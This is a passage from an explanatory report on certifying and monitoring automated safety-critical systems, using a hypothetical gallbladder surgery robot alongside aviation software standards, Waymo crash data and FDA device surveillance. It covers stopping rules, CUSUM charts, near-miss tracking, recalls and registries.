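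Early access to the gallbladder robot offers less benefit, since the robot needs a surgeon in the room. Suppose the FDA authorised it after 300 injury-free operations but limited it to another 2,700 patients until their results were known. If the robot seriously injured 5 patients in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for surgeons, it would cause about 11 extra injuries among the 2,700 patients, and 2,800 in a year of national use without the cap. If it injured only 1 patient in 10,000, it would prevent about 2 injuries among the 2,700 patients, and 630 in a year of national use. The cap removes most of the early benefit along with most of the danger, so the main reason to authorise the robot early would be to learn its injury rate sooner.

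## How aircraft and driverless cars are certified

Regulators of aircraft and cars need failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate before release. Aviation authorities therefore certify how engineers develop the software. Driverless cars reached the road under looser rules, and one company's cars have now driven far enough for their injury rate to be compared with that of human drivers.

### How severity sets the limit in aviation

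The permitted probability of a failure on an airliner depends on how bad the consequences would be. American and European guidance use the same scale. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets development objectives for each level of severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
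| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the figure of 1 in 1 billion from an accident rate. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an arbitrary number according to the guidance, and gave each an equal share of that rate.

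The guidance also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This protects passengers if an engineer's estimate of a very small probability is badly wrong.

### Certifying how software is made

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. New software has no such record, and measuring a failure rate of 1 in 1 billion is infeasible because, by Butler and Finelli's estimate, the tests would take a million years. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software and warns engineers not to infer one from the software's level.

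At level A, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code the tests missed. People other than the developers have to verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

The strictest coverage rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the gallbladder robot's software permits a cut only if the surgeon has approved it, the instrument is still and the clips are in place. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with only a single, different condition false each time.

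Code coverage is much less informative for a neural network because the network runs the same calculations on every image. A single image could exercise every line of code while testing almost none of what the network has learned.

### What aviation's record proves

Supporters of DO-178C often point out that investigators have not traced any fatal airliner crash to certified software that departed from its requirements. But even this record can't confirm that the software meets the limit. If one type of aircraft flew 100 million hours without a catastrophe caused by software, the upper bound on the rate of such catastrophes would be 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit. Confirming that the software meets the limit would take 3 billion hours, and engineers would have changed the software long before then.

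The record also can't show how much the standard contributed. Airliners have backup systems and trained pilots, and manufacturers tend to change proven designs gradually. Software written to a weaker standard might have done nearly as well under those conditions.

Software can also meet its requirements and still kill people. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software that worked as specified responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the software as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The gallbladder robot's fault tree makes a similar assumption about the supervising surgeon, and careful programming would not correct it.

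### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems in factories and other industrial sites, sets numerical failure targets for its four safety integrity levels. Engineers choose a level for each safeguard based on how much it must reduce risk.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
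|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

If surgeons needed the gallbladder robot's emergency stop in 1 operation in 20, a hospital doing 200 operations a year would use it about ten times, so the hourly figures would apply.

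Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults, such as a worn relay. For software, the standard instead recommends techniques for each level, much as in aviation. A program built for level 3 has therefore met that level's development requirements, but engineers may not have measured its failure rate. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

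### Machine learning rules for aircraft

EASA (2026) explains why learned software doesn't fit the older approach in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Engineers normally break a requirement for the whole system into requirements for its parts, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data and may be hard to describe that way. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the network works on new cases, and what conditions it is meant for. It also says AI cannot be a reason to lower safety expectations.

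Europe's detailed rules are still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second set was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first set but not the second. EASA also published a proposed third issue of its machine learning guidance in June 2026.

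EASA's scale for AI runs from level 0, where the system only processes information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. The gallbladder robot would be at level 2, because it acts automatically under human oversight. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the new rules, bases them on guidance for levels 1 and 2, so level 3 systems are further from approval.

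The US FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap, which is a plan rather than a set of rules. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they are installed from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. American and European engineers have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. Neither the roadmap nor EASA's September paper offers a way to show that a machine-learning system fails less than once in a billion hours.

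### The miles needed to match human drivers

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because it takes more data to distinguish two similar rates.

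Prior evidence changes the first figure considerably. Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem, with a prior belief that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. Assessors who were 90% sure of this would need 69 million miles without a death, while those who were 10% sure would need 476 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Their calculation applies much less to what companies could learn after sales began, and it concerns deaths, which are far rarer than injuries.

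### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and crash data. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, about the same distance as in the RAND calculation.

The company's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

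The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, preprint) compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. During the study period (2021 to 2024), companies had to report even trivial contact by a driverless car, whereas human drivers often reported nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

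| Comparison | Waymo miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes with vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | All crashes worth reporting | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
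| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

The last two intervals are based on Waymo's totals of about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58. The intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the human rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, so the true number of serious crashes could be higher. If Waymo had missed three, the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 90%.

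The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong. About half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of the 78 serious crashes it reported between August 2025 and March 2026. Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars, which were involved in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the preprint. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by 95%.

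The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers at the average rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result. In 2025, people died in two crashes that involved driverless Waymos, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, although other drivers appear to have caused both. With only those two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 2.2 in the preprint's data.

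The human rate of 2.2 is higher than RAND's 1.09 because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, and one crash can involve several vehicles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) overstates the uncertainty about injuries, given current data, but its title is still accurate about deaths.

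All these figures combine many versions of the software. An update released last week inherits the record without having earned it.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Researchers have to decide which human drivers to use for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while a preprint by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dangerous, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The preprint covers the wider urban area and makes no such adjustment. Removing only the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%.

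Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair description of how people drive, but they warn that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe".

The UK has chosen a stricter comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act gives no number, and finding one is difficult because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10% of the miles and had 40% of the serious crashes, the other drivers would have serious crashes at two-thirds of the average rate per mile. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's 95% reduction would shrink only to 92%, but a car that only matched the average would not meet the standard.

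This benchmark would be easier to calculate in surgery, where hospitals record who did each operation. A regulator could compare the robot with surgeons who have done more than 80 gallbladder removals, rather than with all surgeons.

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another method if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American average used in the RAND calculation. A manufacturer relying only on driving data would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet the limit. At the same average speed, Waymo's mileage equals about 11 million hours.

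### Arguing that a system is safe

When companies cannot prove directly that a system is safe, they often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo relies on a safety case before releasing its cars. After release, it uses crash statistics to check the process that produced the safety case, but does not treat them as proof that the cars are safe enough.

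Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems. The top claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", is too vague to test, so whoever writes the case divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They also have to justify the division, because the smaller claims could all be true without covering every danger.

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look only for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson made this criticism in 2011 and urged engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

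Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases also point out that people seeking approval produce test reports and checklists too, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask authors to include criticism in the document itself by listing "defeaters", reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it, and answering each one. Somebody can also write a counter-case arguing that the claim is wrong. The table shows how this could work for the gallbladder robot.

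| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network misidentifies the duct in at most 7 operations per 1,000 | 427 recorded operations without an error | Surgeons may have marked the wrong duct in some recordings |
| The surgeon catches 9 in 10 of these errors | 29 planted errors, all caught | Real errors may occur in patients whose anatomy also confuses the surgeon |
| A stop command always takes priority | A formal proof | The proof assumes that the stop button works |
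| The fault tree covers nearly all causes of injury | A review by surgeons and engineers | The surgeon may expose the wrong duct before the robot starts |

The last defeater could account for almost the whole error budget, and an author who wanted approval might not think of it. A certifier could reduce that danger by having an independent team write the counter-case. Reviewers would still often have to rely on judgement to assess the answers, because calculating how much each doubt should lower confidence is a research problem, according to Bloomfield and colleagues.

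### Applying these methods to surgery

The aviation scale is too strict to use for the robot's limit. A serious injury to one person would count as "hazardous" on that scale, with a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour. If the robot worked for five minutes in each operation, that would allow one injury in 120 million operations, whereas surgeons cause about one in 1,000.

Part of the difference is that surgical patients are already ill and accept a risk for their own benefit, whereas pedestrians near a driverless car have not agreed to the risk. An airline can also cancel a flight if its aircraft isn't safe, but postponing an operation leaves the patient with the disease. These differences justify a higher limit for surgery, provided that patients know the risk they are accepting.

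Comparing the robot with human surgeons is also harder because their patients may differ in how ill they are. Waymo can adjust for differences between streets using public records of crash locations and traffic levels. Surgical researchers don't have equally good records of inflammation.

Surgeons perform far fewer operations than people drive miles. Waymo's comparison for serious injuries is based on about 58 crashes that human drivers would have been expected to have. At 1 injury per 1,000 operations, surgeons would have to perform 58,000 operations to cause 58 injuries, which would take 290 hospitals a year at 200 operations each. But a robot 95% safer than those surgeons would have an 86% chance of completing 2,995 operations without an injury, so a large improvement could show up much sooner.

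Operating conditions also vary more in surgery. Waymo chooses which streets its cars use, and they drive the same ones thousands of times. The cities in its comparison get little snow. In surgery, each patient's anatomy is new to the robot, and the surgeon may not know how difficult the anatomy is until the operation has begun. Even a long record from one hospital would therefore be weaker evidence about another hospital than the number of operations suggests.

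Aviation's development rules would suit the robot's ordinary software, including the programs that limit its force and handle the stop command. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would suit the whole system. Under that rule, misidentifying one duct could never be enough to cause a cut. The robot would need an independent second check, and the surgeon's approval wouldn't count as one if the surgeon relied on the same picture.

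## Monitoring failures after release

Hospitals will use the gallbladder robot on many more patients than any trial included, so they may see failures that testing missed. They need a record of every operation to notice a rise in injuries, and a rule, written beforehand, for when the robot must stop.

### Counting operations and injuries

The record should include every operation the robot starts, whether it finishes, hands over to the surgeon or is stopped. Each entry should list the software version, the type of anatomy, the degree of inflammation and whether surgeons rebuilt the bile duct within a year. The follow-up is the part most likely to fail, because an injured patient may go to a different hospital for the repair.

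The simplest stopping rule, borrowed from software teams, halts the robot once it exceeds its annual error budget. If 30 hospitals each do 200 operations a year, a limit of 1 injury in 1,000 operations allows 6 injuries in total. But a robot whose true injury rate is exactly at the limit has a 39% chance of causing 7 or more injuries in a given year, and the rule would then suspend it even though its rate is acceptable.

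### A running score

A sequential test gives fewer false alarms. Suppose the hospitals want to distinguish the permitted rate of 1 injury in 1,000 operations from a rate of 3 in 1,000. After each operation, a computer updates the same probability ratio as in the sequential trials described earlier, but keeps its logarithm as a score, so each result adds or subtracts a fixed amount. An injury is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10. An operation without an injury is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts about 0.002.

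If the hospitals accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting the higher rate, the alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which is a score of about 2.89. Three injuries in the first 200 operations would trigger it, as would four in the first 750.

If the robot's true injury rate is 3 in 1,000, every 1,000 operations add about 3.3 to the score and subtract 2.0, a gain of 1.3. Reaching the limit of 2.89 takes roughly 2,200 operations and six or seven injuries, or slightly more because the last injury usually carries the score past the limit. One hospital would need 11 years to do that many operations, while all 30 together would need four or five months.

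The standard test also ends in the robot's favour if the score falls to −2.25. That suits a trial, but a robot in use can get worse later, so monitoring has to continue. Letting the score keep falling would delay the alarm. After 10,000 operations at the permitted rate, the score would average about −9, and if the injury rate then tripled, it would take about 7,000 operations just to climb back to zero. The usual solution is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which resets any negative score to zero, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains. The table gives average results for a chart that starts at zero and sounds the alarm at 2.89.

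| True injury rate | Operations before the alarm | Injuries by then | Time for 30 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (false alarm) | about 24,000 | 24 | 4 years |
| 2 in 1,000 | about 3,900 | 8 | 8 months |
| 3 in 1,000 | about 1,800 | 5 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 | about 340 | 3 or 4 | 3 weeks |

The chart runs indefinitely and will eventually give a false alarm, so it has no fixed 5% risk of one. One false alarm in 24,000 operations is tolerable for 30 hospitals, but a national fleet doing 700,000 operations a year would have one every 12 days. Raising the alarm limit to 8 would reduce that to about one in seven years. Detecting a tripled injury rate would then take about 5,700 operations and 17 injuries, or three days of national use. At that scale, most of the delay comes from waiting for doctors to discover the injuries.

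Unrecorded injuries also delay the alarm. If a third of injuries go unrecorded, a rate of 3 in 1,000 looks like 2 in 1,000. The alarm then sounds after 3,900 operations instead of 1,800, by which time about 12 patients have been injured.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's risk. In their simulations, it detected changes better than another popular chart. They also warn that pooling results over a period before reviewing them can delay detection. With risk adjustment, an injury-free operation on a patient with three times the usual risk would subtract 0.006 instead of 0.002. This is fairer to hospitals that treat difficult patients, but it compares the robot's results with what was expected for those patients, not with the limit of 1 in 1,000, so a certifier would need both the adjusted and unadjusted charts.

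With the alarm limit at 2.89, a chart that starts at zero cannot signal until at least three patients have been injured. Even a robot with ten times the acceptable injury rate would injure three or four patients before the alarm. Monitoring can stop an unsafe robot from injuring hundreds, but only the evidence gathered before release protects the first patients.

### Setting the rules before the results

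In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplant programme over concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last 10 patients had died, though only half had died within 30 days. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven statistical tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, with a 30-day death rate of 15% as the benchmark. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. Over the whole series, the chance of a false alarm ranged from 0.2% to 28%, depending on the test.

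Poloniecki and colleagues, one of whom was the hospital trust's medical director, concluded that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after bad results appear. If anyone had been running their sequential test, it would have signalled a high death rate at the 56th operation, in 1990.

For the gallbladder robot, the rules should define an injury, set the alarm limit, and name who receives the alarm and who can stop the robot. The person who can stop it should not work for the manufacturer. The rules could also require a pause after any injury in the first 50 operations, because a robot whose injury rate is at the acceptable limit would have only a 5% chance of causing one in that period.

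The rules should also cap the number of patients each new software version may treat before their outcomes are known. One way to set the cap is to divide the number of injuries the certifier could accept in a bad case by the worst plausible injury rate. For example, 5 acceptable injuries and a worst plausible rate of 1 in 100 give a cap of 500 patients. A robot with that injury rate would have less than a 1% chance of injuring none of the 500, so 500 good outcomes would justify a higher cap, as in the staged release described earlier. The 30 hospitals could reach the cap in a month, and the main difficulty would be making them wait for the follow-up results before treating more patients.

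### Near misses

Counting near misses can give a much earlier warning than counting injuries alone. Of the 7 misidentifications per 1,000 operations in the fault tree, 6.3 are near misses and 0.7 lead to injuries. Suppose a software update triples the number of misidentifications to 21 per 1,000. A running score that counts every misidentification, caught or not, would reach 2.89 after about 315 operations, while one that counts only injuries would take about seven times as long. By the 315th operation, this kind of error would have injured fewer than one patient on average.

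This works only if the share of errors that surgeons catch stays the same. Suppose the robot's error rate doesn't change, but surgeons grow used to the robot and catch 7 errors in 10 instead of 9. Injuries from misidentification triple to 2.1 per 1,000, while near misses fall from 6.3 to 4.9. A hospital that tracked only near misses would think the robot had become safer. The hospital therefore needs to track both how many errors the robot makes and what fraction surgeons catch.

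A hospital that relies on surgeons to report near misses will miss many of them, particularly if surgeons expect blame. The robot can log every stop command automatically, so a reviewer can check the video of each one.

American law already covers some near misses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states that a manufacturer must report a malfunction to the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This rule would seem to cover a robot that would have cut the main duct if the surgeon had not intervened.

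### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. A Reuters article published by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined what happened after the addition.

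The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports describe at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

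Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries.

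Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but they don't show whether the rate per operation rose, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period. For example, if surgeons used it 1,000 times a year before the change and 10,000 times a year afterwards, the rate stayed at about 2.5 reports per 1,000 operations. If its use did not grow, the rate rose about ninefold.

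Even a rise in the rate would not show that the AI caused it. Surgeons might have begun using TruDi on harder cases, or publicity might have led more people to report problems. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. To find the cause, investigators would need to know how many operations used each software version, whether the AI feature was in use, and where the screen showed the instrument compared with where it actually was. The lack of these data does not show that TruDi is safe, and a cluster of similar reports about instrument position is a good reason to collect them.

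### What the FDA's database leaves out

The TruDi reports come from MAUDE, a database to which manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events and anyone else can report voluntarily. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of heart devices, notes that MAUDE does not record how many procedures doctors perform. Researchers can therefore use it to see what kinds of problems people report, but not to calculate how often each device fails.

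Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The manufacturers of those devices may have been more diligent about reporting. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. In the only two reports classified as deaths, the death was recorded as unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a serious problem, but the company traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

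Many adverse event reports arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, and they met the deadline for 71% of reports. About 14% were late, including 9% that took more than six months, and the remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates. The headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted on time includes those with missing or invalid dates, so the number known to be late is about 600,000. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

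A six-month delay would make the running score almost useless for a national fleet, which would treat 350,000 more patients in that time.

Some injuries never reach the FDA. Martin Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, and his colleagues reviewed reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2012 and found 245 events, including 71 deaths, according to CMAJ. They also searched court records and news stories for cases missing from the FDA's database. The Hospitalist reports that they found eight cases that had not been properly reported, including five that were never reported and two that were reported only after press coverage. Their search can't show how common under-reporting is, because most injuries lead to neither a lawsuit nor a news story.

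### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are easier to count, although a recall may require only a correction, not removal of the device from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through 510(k). Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

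Part of the early peak may come from the short follow-up. A device cleared in 2024 could only have an early recall, because the study ended that November. The researchers also counted each device affected by a recall separately, so one fault could count several times.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Forty-three had been recalled, half of them within 15 months of authorisation. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. The link was weaker after adjustment for other differences. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. The clearest result was for devices that combine software with hardware, a category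 that includes surgical robots. Their recall risk was about 4.5 times that of software alone.

Overall, AI devices do not seem to be recalled unusually often. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% had been recalled by July 2023, a lower share than for other devices cleared through 510(k). But a company can recall a device only after someone notices a problem, so a low recall rate could mean either that the devices are safe or that monitoring is poor.

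### Registries and recorders

A registry avoids most of these problems by enrolling every patient who has a given procedure, whether or not anything goes wrong. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance Of Medical-Device Safety*, used one to monitor Mynx, a device that closes the hole in a leg artery after a heart procedure. The American College of Cardiology, which runs the registry, reports in *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) that they had data on 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013. These patients had a significantly higher risk of bleeding and other complications in the blood vessel than patients with similar devices. Monitoring produced the first alerts within 12 months.

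The comparison was possible because the same registry covered patients who received other devices. A gallbladder registry should therefore include operations in which surgeons do the clipping and cutting themselves. Doctors would still choose which patients the robot treated, so researchers would have to adjust for differences in inflammation and anatomy.

Several researchers want monitoring of this kind to become routine. An editorial published with the late-reporting study calls for active surveillance using data from ordinary healthcare visits. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The robot's clearance could expire after a set number of patients, which would also enforce the exposure cap. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every three months on significant changes in training data or conditions of use.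 That may be often enough for slow changes, such as a shift toward older patients at a hospital, but the national fleet would treat 175,000 people between reports.

A registry shows that injuries have increased, but usually not why. To find the cause, investigators need a recorder on the robot, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It should save the camera video, the tube the network identified as the duct, each instruction, the forces on the instruments and every stop command. Manufacturers investigating reports in MAUDE often could not get basic facts from the people who filed the reports. A recorder would supply many of those facts, though surgeons might resist one if lawyers could use every recording against them. Hospitals would also have to protect patients' privacy and keep the manufacturer from deleting or editing the only copy.

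### When the budget runs out

When the alarm sounds, the safest first step is to stop the robot from cutting at every hospital that uses the same software. This has relatively little downside in gallbladder surgery because a surgeon is already in the room and can clip and cut by hand. But suspending a robot that treated strokes where no specialist was available could leave patients untreated, so its rules might restrict its use first and suspend it only at a higher alarm limit.

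Investigators then look for the cause, which determines what happens next.

| Finding | Response | Evidence needed for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| No cause found | Keep the robot suspended | A check that the count was right, and a review of every recorded near miss |
| The latest update introduced the fault | Return to the previous version | A good record for that version in the same conditions |
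| Injuries are confined to one type of patient | Exclude those patients | Proof that staff or the robot can recognise them before the first clip |
| Surgeons are missing more errors | Have surgeons make the cuts | A test with planted errors, such as 29 caught out of 29 |
| The network misidentifies the duct | Retrain it | 427 new operations without a misidentification |

Restricting the robot to certain patients lets most operations continue, but investigators can easily mistake a coincidence among the injured patients for a pattern. If half of all patients have some harmless feature, there is a 1 in 64 chance that six injured patients will all share it. If investigators check 20 unrelated features of this kind, there is a 27% chance that all six will share at least one. Investigators should therefore confirm the pattern in near misses or a simulator before relying on it.

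Hospitals can test whether a retrained network finds the duct correctly, without putting patients at risk. The surgeon marks the duct and operates by hand, while the robot only records which tube it would have cut. The 30 hospitals could complete 427 such operations in less than a month, although they would need dye imaging or another independent check when the robot's choice differs from the surgeon's mark. Engineers can also use recordings of the original failures to check whether the fix works on those cases, but they can't count the recordings as new test cases if they used them for retraining. The operations done by hand don't test what happens after the robot touches the tissue.

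Some alarms will be false, and investigators will find nothing wrong. But finding nothing does not prove that an alarm was false, so the robot should still return under its original cap of 500 patients. Its score could restart at 1.45, halfway to the alarm, instead of at zero. Two injuries in the next 375 operations would then stop it again.

Meeting these conditions doesn't show that a retrained robot injures fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, because much of the evidence about the old version may no longer apply after an update.
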